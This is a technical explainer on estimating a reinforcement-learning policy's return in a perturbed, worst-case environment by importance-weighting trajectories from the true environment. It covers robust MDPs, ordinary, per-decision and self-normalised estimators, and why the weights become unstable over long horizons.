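# Estimating returns in a perturbed environment by reweighting trajectories from the true one

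## Background: policies, worst-case environments and importance sampling

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, may do well where the agent learned it but badly after conditions change, such as when a floor gets wet, a motor wears or a supplier becomes less reliable. Trajectory reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how badly the policy would do, without running it under the new conditions. The agent records runs in the environment it has, called the true environment. An analyst then weights each run by how much more or less likely it would have been in a hypothetical worse environment, called the perturbed environment. The method combines two older bodies of theory: robust Markov decision processes, which describe the worse environments, and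 importance sampling, which supplies the weights.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. "Markov" means that what comes next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

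*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) has an example small enough to work by hand. It has three states, which we call start, good and bad. The agent can go left or right from start. Left leads to good with probability p and to bad with probability 1 − p, and right swaps the two probabilities. From good or bad, the agent returns to start at the next step, whatever it does. Each visit to good gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

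Suppose p = 0.8 in the true environment, and let P be its kernel. A trajectory is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of its rewards, here with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return. An agent that always goes left has a 0.8 chance of collecting a reward at each of steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the value of that policy is 0.8 × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = 0.8γ/(1 − γ²), or about 3.79 when γ = 0.9.

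The probability of any trajectory is a product in which policy and kernel alternate:

μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here μ is the distribution of starting states, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the subscripts are step numbers. Most of the reweighting method follows from this product, because a change to the environment or to the agent alters only some of the factors.

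### Uncertainty sets and the robust value

A transition kernel is usually estimated from historical data and carries statistical error. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objected that practitioners computed the best policy as though the estimate were exact, although errors in it can seriously degrade the result. The robust approach replaces the single kernel with a set of kernels, called the uncertainty set, and scores a policy by its robust value, which is its lowest expected return over that set. This minimisation is often described as an adversary choosing the kernel. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, had already treated the problem as a game. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a robust theory at about the same time as Iyengar, and the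 journal versions of both papers date from 2005. The algorithm in Bossens and Nitanda (2025), *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, comes close to implementing a literal adversary by training the transition kernel against the policy.

In the three-state example, suppose p can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst case for the agent that always goes left is p = 0.6, so the agent's robust value is about 2.84, compared with 3.79 in the true environment.

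Most of the theory assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. Iyengar's version lets the adversary choose separately at each state and action. Later authors call this sa-rectangularity, to distinguish it from s-rectangularity, which requires independence only between states. The set just described is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because a single number p governs both left and right. An agent that tosses a fair coin between left and right reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and its robust value is about 2.37. If the adversary could instead choose the two success rates independently, from 0.6 to 0.9 for left and from 0.1 to 0.4 for right, it would choose 0.6 and 0.1. The agent would then reach the good state 35 per cent of the time, and the robust value would fall to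 about 1.66. No single p produces that combination, so rectangularity can yield a worst case that the analyst does not believe possible. Iyengar himself warned that the assumption is not always appropriate.

Rectangularity makes the worst case tractable to compute. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set, one can start from any guess at the values of the states, let the adversary minimise reward plus discounted future value at each state, and repeat. Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Without rectangularity, even this evaluation can be intractable, which he proves using an example with only one action, so the policy has no choices to make. The states are the n nodes of a network, and the reward is 1 at the starting node. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities along the network's links, provided that the probabilities into each node also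 sum to 1, and tries to keep the process away from the starting node. The value cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can reach this bound exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a circuit that visits every node once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is NP-hard, so finding the worst kernel is too.

Evaluating a policy under one given perturbed kernel, Q, is much easier. With an explicit table of Q, it means solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. Reweighting trajectories estimates the same value by sampling, but this still requires a candidate Q. If Q belongs to the uncertainty set, the policy's value under Q cannot be lower than its robust value, so even a perfect estimate at one Q gives only an upper bound on the robust value. Trying many candidates and keeping the lowest estimate tightens the bound but introduces a downward bias, since the lowest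 of many noisy estimates tends to be one that came out too low.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also distinguish an adversary that picks its kernel once from one that may pick a new kernel at every step. A fixed kernel fits how statisticians build confidence sets, but the resulting game seems hard to solve. Letting the kernel vary makes the game solvable by dynamic programming but gives a more pessimistic answer, though with discounting the gap between the two games' answers vanishes as the horizon grows. Reweighting usually takes Q as fixed, but if Q changed over time, the only difference would be that the ratios did too.

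The worst case matters because a policy with a good average return can still fail badly in the conditions its designers most fear. Testing a policy directly under severe disturbance may be dangerous, expensive or impossible, depending on the system. Flying a delivery drone over a town in a gale could injure people, and the operator of a dam cannot create a once-in-a-century flood for a test. A simulator removes the danger but reintroduces the gap between simulation and reality, which Bossens and Nitanda mention among the motives for robust methods.

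### Importance sampling on a single random variable

Importance sampling answers a question about one distribution with samples from another. Let a random variable take the value x with probability P(x) where the data come from and with probability Q(x) in the case of interest, and let f(x) be some quantity whose average under Q the analyst wants. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · f(x) = E_P[(Q/P) f].

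So the analyst draws samples from P, multiplies each f(x) by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), and takes the ordinary average.

Suppose a step left from the start state reaches the good state with probability p = 0.8 in the true environment and 0.6 in the perturbed one, and otherwise reaches the bad state. The ratio of perturbed to true probability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the good state and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the bad state. Let f be 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad state. Weighting f by this ratio and taking the expectation over steps in the true environment gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 × 0 = 0.6, which is the probability of reaching the good state in the perturbed environment.

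With a finite sample, the reweighted estimates are usually inexact. Suppose that 83 of 100 steps end in good and 17 in bad. The estimated perturbed probabilities are then 83 × 0.75/100 = 0.6225 for good and 17 × 2/100 = 0.34 for bad, while the correct values are 0.6 and 0.4. The sample frequency of bad was three percentage points too low, and the ratio of 2 doubled that error to six. The two estimates do not add up to 1 because the ratios average 1 in expectation but not in every sample. This error is mild. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

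McGill University's *Importance Sampling and Variance Reduction* notes that the identity requires the sampling distribution to cover everything the target distribution covers. For transition kernels, this is the support condition: every transition possible under Q must also be possible under P. Transitions possible only under P don't invalidate the identity, because their ratio is zero.

When the condition fails, the estimate can be wrong and still show no variance. Suppose left leads to the good state with certainty in the true environment but with probability 0.6 in the perturbed one, and the bad state now carries a penalty of 10. The correct perturbed expectation is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. Every sample reaches the good state and has a ratio of 0.6, so the estimate is always +0.6. The only sign of the error is that the ratios average 0.6 instead of 1.

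Whether the support condition holds depends partly on how the analyst defines the uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui use the KL divergence, the expected log ratio of two distributions, taken under the first. One of their constructions includes a next-state distribution q if its divergence D(q‖p) from a reference p stays below a limit. The divergence is infinite if q gives positive probability to a state that p rules out, so every q in the set satisfies the support condition. Another construction, which they derive from the likelihood of observed transition counts, reverses the arguments to D(p‖q). In that set, q may give positive probability to next states that never occurred in the data, and reweighting the data cannot reveal what happens in those states.

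Some methods require more than the support condition. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) estimates robust values from sampled trajectories in problems too large for exact dynamic programming. Its convergence proof requires the ratio of every kernel in the uncertainty set to the sampled kernel to stay below 1/γ, except for transitions into terminal states. With γ = 0.9 this bound is about 1.11, so the bad state's ratio of 2 in the example above violates it. The importance-sampling identity needs no such bound, but it guarantees only that the estimate is correct on average, not that it is precise.

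### Four kinds of change

Conditions can get worse without any change in the transition kernel. Sensors can degrade, motors can misfire, or an engineer can install a different policy. Each change alters different factors in the product that gives a trajectory's probability. The unchanged factors cancel in the importance ratio, leaving only those that differ.

When the perturbed transition probabilities Q replace the true ones P, the policy's factors cancel. The per-step ratio is Q(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next state, and a trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios along it.

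If the policy changes to π′ but the environment stays the same, the kernel cancels instead, and the ratio is π′(a | s)/π(a | s). An analyst who knows both policies can compute this ratio without knowing anything about how the environment works.

Perturbed observations do not change the environment's dynamics, but the agent acts on a corrupted reading o instead of the state s. If the reading has probability ν(o | s) and the policy has no memory, the agent behaves as if it followed the policy π_ν(a | s) = Σ_o ν(o | s) π(a | o). The importance ratio at each step is π_ν(a | s)/π(a | s), because the transition kernel again cancels. This formula fails if the policy has memory, since a false reading can then influence actions many steps later.

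When actions are perturbed, the importance ratio depends on whether the trajectory records the intended action or the executed one. Suppose the agent intends left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25, and the perturbed environment flips its intended action one time in ten. The agent then executes left with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the trajectory records executed actions, P cancels and the ratios are 0.70/0.75 ≈ 0.93 for left and 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 for right. If it records intended actions, the flip becomes part of the transition kernel. An intended left then reaches the good state with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 instead of 0.8, so its ratios are 0.74/0.8 = 0.925 for good and 0.26/0.2 = 1.3 for bad. By symmetry, the ratios for an intended right are 1.3 for good and 0.925 for bad. Both calculations give a 0.62 probability of reaching the good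 state, down from 0.65 in the true environment.

The intended-action and executed-action ratios agree as long as the reward does not depend on which of the two actions is counted, but they require different data. Under the policy that always goes left, the executed-action ratios fail because the data contain no steps to the right to reweight. The intended-action ratios still work, provided the analyst knows P.

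## Deriving the trajectory weight and its estimators

### From two probabilities to one weight

Take a trajectory τ with T transitions, from a starting state s₀ to a final state s_T. In the true environment it has probability

Pr_P(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where the product runs over t = 1, …, T. Its probability in the perturbed environment, Pr_Q(τ), has Q in place of P and is otherwise the same. Dividing Pr_Q(τ) by Pr_P(τ) therefore cancels μ and every π, which leaves the trajectory weight:

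W(τ) = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T, where ρₜ = Q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The analyst does not need to know the policy to compute this weight. The agent could be an uninterpretable neural network or a human operator. It could even have memory, because its choices would still have the same probabilities in both environments given the same history.

Reinforcement learning more often uses importance sampling for off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a target policy π′ from data that a different behaviour policy π collected in the same environment. In this setting the transition probabilities cancel and only the policy ratios remain, as *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out. This is convenient because an engineer usually has code for both policies but no exact model of the world. If the behaviour policy is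 unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the recorded actions, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

This convenience disappears when the environment changes, because the weight then depends on the transition probabilities. The analyst can estimate P from data from the true environment, but those data cannot determine Q, which the analyst must choose or learn from another source.

If the policy and the environment both change, only μ cancels, and the weight is

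W(τ) = ∏ₜ [π′(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) / π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)] · ρₜ.

In the three-state example, suppose the recorded agent chose left or right with equal probability, and the analyst wants to evaluate an agent that goes left with probability 0.9. A step left that reaches the good state has weight (0.9/0.5) × (0.6/0.8) = 1.35.

*Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) dates importance sampling to 1949 and credits *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) with introducing it to off-policy reinforcement learning. The 2000 paper does cite one predecessor, a weighted method that Sutton and Barto described briefly in their 1998 textbook. The 2000 paper's estimators use policy ratios, and replacing those with the transition ratios ρₜ gives estimators for a changed environment.

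Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, derived a formula of this kind for robots. They change only the transition kernel, keeping the policy, rewards and starting states fixed. Their data come mostly from a simulator, and Q describes the real world rather than an adversary's choice, but the algebra is the same.

### A robot that slips

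The rest of the derivation and later sections use the following example. A robot takes 50 steps. At each step it slips with probability 0.10 in the true environment and 0.20 in the perturbed one, perhaps because the floor is wet. The reward is −1 for each slip and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the return is minus the number of slips. The policy's value is −5 in the true environment and −10 in the perturbed one.

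A slip leaves the robot's state unchanged and so has no effect on later steps. The log does include it, however, and for computing ratios the slip counts as part of the outcome of the transition. The per-step ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2 for a slip and 0.80/0.90 = 8/9 for a clean step. A trajectory with k slips therefore has weight

W = 2ᵏ × (8/9)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

The weight is about 0.16 for 5 slips and 9.2 for 10. Replacing a clean step with a slip multiplies the weight by 2.25, and the weight passes 1 between 7 and 8 slips. The binomial distribution gives the same weight for 10 slips, since exactly 10 occur in about 1.5 per cent of true runs and 14 per cent of perturbed runs, which is 9.2 times as often.

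### Two unbiased estimators

Let rₜ be the reward at step t, which depends on sₜ and aₜ, and let G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ be the return. In the slip example rₜ is −1 if the robot slipped on step t and 0 otherwise. The analyst has n independent trajectories from the true environment, numbered by i. The ordinary estimator multiplies each return by its trajectory's weight and takes the average:

ordinary = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ.

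This estimator is unbiased, which means that its expectation is correct for any n. The proof is the importance-sampling identity with whole trajectories in place of single outcomes:

E_P[W G] = Σ_τ Pr_P(τ) · (Pr_Q(τ)/Pr_P(τ)) · G(τ) = Σ_τ Pr_Q(τ) · G(τ) = E_Q[G].

The second equality requires the support condition. If the condition fails and all returns are zero or negative, as with slips, the missing trajectories can only raise the expected estimate, so the perturbed environment looks safer than it is.

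The ordinary estimator has an odd feature. It multiplies the cost of a slip on step 1 by the ratios for steps 2 to 50, although nothing that happens on those steps can affect whether the robot slipped on step 1. The per-decision estimator removes these irrelevant factors. It weights each reward by the ratios up to that reward only:

per-decision = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ, where wₜ = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₜ and w₀ = 1.

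Precup and colleagues chose the name because their ratios were for the agent's decisions. The name is still used here, although the ratios are for the environment's transitions. Katdare and colleagues also derive a formula of this type.

To see that the per-decision estimator is unbiased, consider the ratio that comes just after step t. Given the current state and action, its expectation under P is

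Σ_s′ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) · Q(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)/P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) = Σ_s′ Q(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) = 1.

The same holds at every later step. Start with the final ratio, ρ_T, and take its expectation given everything before it. The result is 1, so the ratio disappears from the product. Then do the same with ρ_T₋₁, and continue back to ρₜ₊₁. The reward rₜ is already known at step t, so removing the later ratios does not alter the expectation:

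E_P[W rₜ] = E_P[wₜ rₜ · ρₜ₊₁ ⋯ ρ_T] = E_P[wₜ rₜ].

Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over t shows that the per-decision and ordinary estimators have the same expectation, E_Q[G]. Precup and colleagues use the same argument to prove their version for policy ratios.

The two estimators can still assign very different contributions to the same run. If the robot slips on step 1 and then takes 49 clean steps, the ordinary estimator gives the run a contribution of 2 × (8/9)⁴⁹ × (−1), or about −0.006, while the per-decision estimator gives it −2. If the only slip comes on step 50, both give about −0.006.

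### Self-normalised estimators

The weights average 1 in expectation but rarely in an actual sample. The self-normalised estimator, which statisticians also call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

self-normalised = Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

This estimator is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the observed return, whose expectation in the slip example is −5 instead of −10. But the estimator is consistent: it converges to the correct value as n grows. If the numerator and denominator are both divided by n, they converge to E_Q[G] and 1 by the law of large numbers. The ordinary and per-decision estimators are also consistent, because each is an average of independent terms with the right expectation. *Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics* (2013) describes the tradeoff as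 accepting a slight bias in return for smaller variance, but the bias may not be slight when there are few trajectories or a few weights dominate.

Suppose one run has 5 slips and a weight of 0.16, and another has 10 slips and a weight of 9.2. The ordinary estimate is (0.16 × (−5) + 9.2 × (−10))/2, or about −46. The self-normalised estimate divides the same sum by the total weight, 9.36, instead of by 2, which gives −9.9. It is a weighted average of the observed returns, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The ordinary estimate can fall outside that range. From the run with 10 slips alone it would be −92, although the return over 50 steps cannot be lower than −50.

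Self-normalisation also prevents the choice of zero on the reward scale from distorting the estimate. For example, counting clean steps instead of slips adds 50 to every return. The self-normalised estimate from the same two runs rises by exactly 50, from −9.9 to 40.1. The ordinary estimate rises from −46 to 188, because the two weights average 4.7 rather than 1.

Self-normalisation can hide a failure of the support condition. In the earlier example, where left always reached the good state in the true environment, the ratios averaged 0.6, which was a sign that something was missing. Self-normalisation divides by this average, so it changes the ordinary estimate from 0.6 to 1, further from the correct −3.4, and removes the warning. An analyst who self-normalises should therefore check the average weight first.

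The last estimator applies the same division to the per-decision weights, separately at each step:

self-normalised per-decision = Σₜ γᵗ · (Σᵢ wᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ / Σᵢ wᵢ,ₜ).

This estimator is also biased but consistent, because at each step the numerator and denominator converge as they do for whole trajectories. Dividing separately at each step matters for consistency. Precup and colleagues print a formula that instead divides the sum of the weighted rewards over all steps by the discounted sum of all the weights. They call it consistent, but in the slip example it would converge to −10/50 = −0.2, the average reward per step, rather than −10.

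The whole procedure needs one pass through the data:

```
input: n trajectories from the true environment, P, Q, γ

for i = 1 to n:
    w[i,0] = 1
    for t = 1 to T:
        ratio  = Q(s[i,t] | s[i,t-1], a[i,t-1])
                 / P(s[i,t] | s[i,t-1], a[i,t-1])
        w[i,t] = w[i,t-1] * ratio
    W[i] = w[i,T]
    G[i] = sum over t of γ^t * r[i,t]

ordinary        = (1/n) * sum over i of W[i] * G[i]
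per_decision    = (1/n) * sum over i,t of γ^t * w[i,t] * r[i,t]
self_normalised = (sum over i of W[i] * G[i])
                  / (sum over i of W[i])
self_normalised_per_decision
                = sum over t of γ^t
                  * (sum over i of w[i,t] * r[i,t])
                  / (sum over i of w[i,t])
```

If a trajectory ends early, the program should extend it to T steps with rewards of 0 and ratios of 1. Otherwise the finished trajectories would drop out of the later denominators, which would distort the self-normalised per-decision estimate.

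A batch of two runs with two steps each is enough to check the code by hand. One run is a slip followed by a clean step, and the other is a clean step followed by a slip. Both runs have weight 16/9. The ordinary estimate is −1.78, the per-decision estimate −1.89, the self-normalised estimate −1, and the self-normalised per-decision estimate −1.19. All four are far from the correct two-step value of −0.4 because this batch has five times as many slips as the true environment produces on average.

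Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 non-terminal states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80 per cent of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50 or 20 per cent of the time. Over up to 1,000 episodes, the ordinary estimator was slow and had high variance, and the self-normalised one did much better. The per-decision estimator was fairly efficient in the long run with the 50 per cent behaviour policy but slow with the 20 per cent one. To the researchers' surprise, their weighted per-decision estimator did poorly with both. The formula as printed converges to the wrong quantity, which would help explain the poor results if they ran it in that form.

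Tree backup, which uses no importance ratios, performed best overall. At each step it averages over all possible actions, using the target policy's probabilities and its own current value estimates for the actions not taken, so the behaviour policy can be unknown. A counterpart for perturbed environments would average over next states using Q, so it would not need P. But it would need Q as an explicit list of probabilities and a value estimate for every listed state, which brings it close to solving the perturbed process by dynamic programming.

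### Improving the policy for the perturbed environment

The same weight lets the analyst improve a policy for the perturbed environment as well as evaluate it. Let the policy π_θ have adjustable parameters θ, and let J_Q(θ) be its value under Q. Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the value fastest. The gradient of a trajectory's probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. Since μ and Q do not contain θ, only the policy's terms survive:

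∇J_Q(θ) = E_Q[G · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)] = E_P[W · G · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

The analyst can estimate the expectation on the right from trajectories in the true environment. There is also a per-decision form, which pairs each reward with the ratios and actions up to that point:

∇J_Q(θ) = E_P[Σₜ γᵗ wₜ rₜ · Σₖ≤ₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ)].

We can check the formula on a single step of the three-state example. Let θ be the probability of going left, and let the reward be 1 for reaching the good state. Going left reaches it with probability 0.8 in the true environment and 0.6 in the perturbed one. For going right, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The gradient is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the true environment and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the perturbed one. The weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for left and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for right, so reweighting the data from the true environment gives 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 2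 = 0.2, which matches the perturbed gradient. Left is still the better choice in the perturbed environment, but its advantage is a third as large.

These formulas assume that the current policy collected the data. After a policy update, the analyst must either collect new trajectories or switch to the combined weight, which includes both policy and transition ratios. The formulas also assume that Q is fixed. If an adversary adapts Q to each new policy, the analyst must recompute the weights at every update.

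### Reweighting a simulator that cannot be altered

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, instead use the trajectory weight to choose a behaviour policy whose data should give a precise estimate of a target policy's value, even if the simulator used for planning has slightly wrong dynamics. They treat this as a game in which an adversary picks the transition kernel that maximizes the variance of the estimate, and the designer picks the behaviour policy that minimizes this maximum.

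The adversary needs to know how the variance responds to changes in the kernel. If the designer can edit the simulator, the adversary can run each candidate kernel and measure the result. Chen and colleagues call this the on-transition setting. In their off-transition setting, the designer can collect data from the simulator but cannot change its transition probabilities; they cite work on treating sepsis as an example. All trajectories then come from the simulator's kernel, here P, so the adversary must evaluate each candidate kernel Q by reweighting them.

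Let Y be an off-policy estimate of the target policy's value from one trajectory, such as the return times the policy ratios. Chen and colleagues multiply it by the trajectory weight to get X = W · Y, which amounts to the combined weight for a changed policy and a changed environment. (Their main text prints the same kernel in the numerator and denominator, which would make W equal to 1. The proof in their appendix has the simulator's kernel in the denominator, as it should.)

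Suppose Q has parameters ω, and let ℓ = Σₜ log Q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) be the log of its transition probabilities along a trajectory. The off-transition theorem gives the gradient of the variance with respect to ω:

∇Var_P(X) = 2 E_P[X² ∇ℓ] − 2 E_P[X] · E_P[X ∇ℓ].

Only W depends on ω, and its gradient is W∇ℓ, so the gradient of X is X∇ℓ. The variance is E_P[X²] − E_P[X]², and differentiating each term gives the theorem. All the expectations are over simulator data, but computing X still requires the simulator's transition probabilities, which a black box that only produces samples does not provide.

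A second theorem adds a penalty to keep the adversary close to the simulator. The adversary now maximises the variance minus η times the KL divergence D(Pr_P‖Pr_Q), where η sets the strength of the penalty. This adds η E_P[∇ℓ] to the gradient, which moves Q towards P by raising the probability that Q assigns to the simulator's trajectories. Chen and colleagues chose this order of the arguments so that the expectation would be over the data they have. As in Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood-based set, this order does not enforce the support condition.

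The corresponding on-transition gradient is E_Q[Y² ∇ℓ] − 2 E_Q[Y] · E_Q[Y ∇ℓ], without the 2 in front of the first term, because the two theorems concern different variances. On-transition, the adversary maximises the variance of Y in the perturbed environment. Off-transition, it maximises the variance of the reweighted estimate X in the simulator, which also includes the variability of the weights.

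One step of the slip example shows how much these two objectives can differ. If the adversary chooses the slip probability q with no penalty, and the behaviour and target policies are the same, the variance of the cost in the perturbed environment is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5. The variance of the reweighted cost in the true environment is q²/0.1 − q² = 9q², which is largest at q = 1. The off-transition adversary would therefore choose q = 1, where direct evaluation has no variance because the robot always slips. The KL penalty rules out exactly q = 1, since it is infinite there, but it does not make the two objectives the same.

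The variance of X is the right target for someone who will keep reweighting simulator data. However, the game that Chen and colleagues set out to solve concerns data collected in the changed environment. For that game, the trajectory weight can convert the on-transition gradient directly, giving E_P[W Y² ∇ℓ] − 2 E_P[W Y] · E_P[W Y ∇ℓ].

Their experiments do not test either off-transition theorem. They used three randomly generated decision processes, the largest with 30 states and 15 actions, and an inventory-management problem. Each reported value comes from 900 runs. When each method was tested on the kernel that was worst for it, variance increased least for their behaviour policy. It increased more for two earlier methods that ignore uncertainty about the dynamics than for plain Monte Carlo evaluation, which runs the target policy and averages its returns. Their policy also had the lowest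 variance when every method was tested on the kernel built against plain Monte Carlo. In both comparisons, the adversary found its kernels by editing the simulator and sampling from the edited version. The convergence proof for the adversary's search also covers only that procedure.

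## Why the weights become unstable, and what helps

All four estimators converge to the correct value, but they may need far more trajectories than anyone can collect, because each trajectory's weight is a product of T ratios whose spread compounds with each step.

### How the spread grows with the horizon

The weight W averages 1 in the true environment, so its variance is E_P[W²] − 1. For a single step, the second moment of the ratio is

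E_P[ρ²] = Σ P · (Q/P)² = Σ Q²/P = 1 + χ²,

where the sums run over next states and χ² = Σ (Q − P)²/P is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the steps are independent and alike, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

E_P[W²] = (1 + χ²)ᵀ.

In the slip example, E_P[ρ²] = 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (8/9)² = 10/9, so χ² = 1/9. The second moment of the trajectory weight doubles about every 6.6 steps, reaching (10/9)⁵⁰ ≈ 194 after 50 steps and about 37,600 after 100.

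The steps of a real decision process are neither independent nor identical, but the same argument still bounds E_P[W²] if we start with the last ratio and work backwards, as in the proof for the per-decision estimator. If χ² lies between c and C at every state and action, E_P[W²] lies between (1 + c)ᵀ and (1 + C)ᵀ. A perturbation that affects only a few steps therefore has little effect on the stability of the weights. If the floor were wet on five of the 50 steps, the second moment would be (10/9)⁵, or about 1.7.

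Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*, give a bound for any pair of distributions. They use the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of E_P[W²]. Write d₂ for its exponential, so that d₂ = E_P[W²]. If no return exceeds B in absolute value, the ordinary estimate from n trajectories satisfies

variance ≤ B² d₂ / n.

The bound holds because the variance of WG is at most E_P[W²G²], which is at most B² E_P[W²]. With continuous states, d₂ can be infinite. The closed form that Metelli and colleagues quote for normal distributions is finite only when the target's variance is less than twice the sampling distribution's. So an adversary that doubles the variance of normally distributed gusts makes the variance of the weights infinite in a single step.

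### What 1,000 trajectories are worth

The effective sample size is n/d₂, where n is the number of trajectories. Metelli and colleagues credit this index to Kong (1992). In the slip example d₂ is 194, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 5.

This index depends only on the weights, but the variance of the estimate also depends on the returns. Calculating that variance requires E_P[W²K²], where K is the number of slips. Multiplying the true probabilities by ρ² and rescaling them raises the slip probability from 0.1 to 0.1 × 4/(10/9) = 0.36, so E_P[W²K²] is 194 times the mean of K² for a robot that slips with probability 0.36. That robot averages 18 slips, with a variance of 11.5, so the mean of K² is 335.5 and the product is about 65,100. Subtracting the squared mean, 100, dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 8.1, while the correct value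 is −10. Running the policy 1,000 times in the perturbed environment would give a standard error of 0.09. The ordinary estimator would need about eight million trajectories from the true environment to match that.

Runs with 18 or more slips contribute about 70 per cent of the second moment but occur only about once in 1.3 million true runs. A run with exactly 18 slips has a weight of about 6,050, so a single one in a batch of 1,000 would lower the estimate by 109. Nearly every batch contains no such run, and the analyst cannot tell from the batch what is missing.

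In about three batches out of four, no run has more than 13 slips. A batch that matches the expected frequencies up to 13 slips and contains nothing beyond gives an ordinary estimate of −8.3. The standard error computed from that sample is about 1.6, a fifth of the true figure, and the effective sample size is about 45 instead of 5. The estimate is unbiased only because very rare batches give hugely negative values, so most batches make the wet floor look safer than it is.

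Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this failure is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof can be impractically large (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also show the effect at realistic sizes by reweighting 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, but the actual error did not.

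Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaging it over repeated batches and accepting the sample size if the average is below, say, 0.01. In the slip batch above, a run with 13 slips has a weight of 105, about 12 per cent of the total, so the sample size correctly fails the check. However, the check can also pass when it shouldn't. In a case they construct, one outcome among N carries half of the target probability. Until that outcome is sampled, all the weights are equal and the check passes.

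### Two answers to how many trajectories are enough

Using the variance also overestimates the sample size needed, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis. Their main theorem gives a requirement of roughly exp(D(Q‖P)) samples, where D is the KL divergence between whole trajectories. In the slip example, each step adds 0.2 × log 2 + 0.8 × log(8/9) = 0.044 to D, so 50 steps give 2.22. The requirement is therefore about exp(2.22) = 9.2 samples, compared with 194 based on the second moment.

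Multiplying by W turns an expectation under P into one under Q, so E_P[W²] = E_Q[W]. The two numbers are therefore different averages of the weight over runs in the perturbed environment. The arithmetic mean is 194, and the geometric mean is exp(D(Q‖P)). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that taking logarithms before averaging dampens the rare, very large weights. The gap between the two measures has no upper limit. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the mean absolute error is moderate, and defines an effective sample size based on the KL divergence. In the slip example, this effective sample size is 1,000/9.2, or about 109, compared with 5 using the arithmetic mean.

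The second moment determines the squared error averaged over all batches, including the roughly one in 1,300 that contains a run with 18 or more slips. The KL divergence is a guide to the error in a typical batch. It does not show that ten trajectories are enough for the slip example, because the theorem also allows a margin for the fluctuations of log W under Q. Their standard deviation here is 2.3, which corresponds to a factor of ten in either direction. For 1,000 runs, the theorem's explicit bound on the mean absolute error is about 12, which is larger than the value being estimated, though Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to make their bounds tight.

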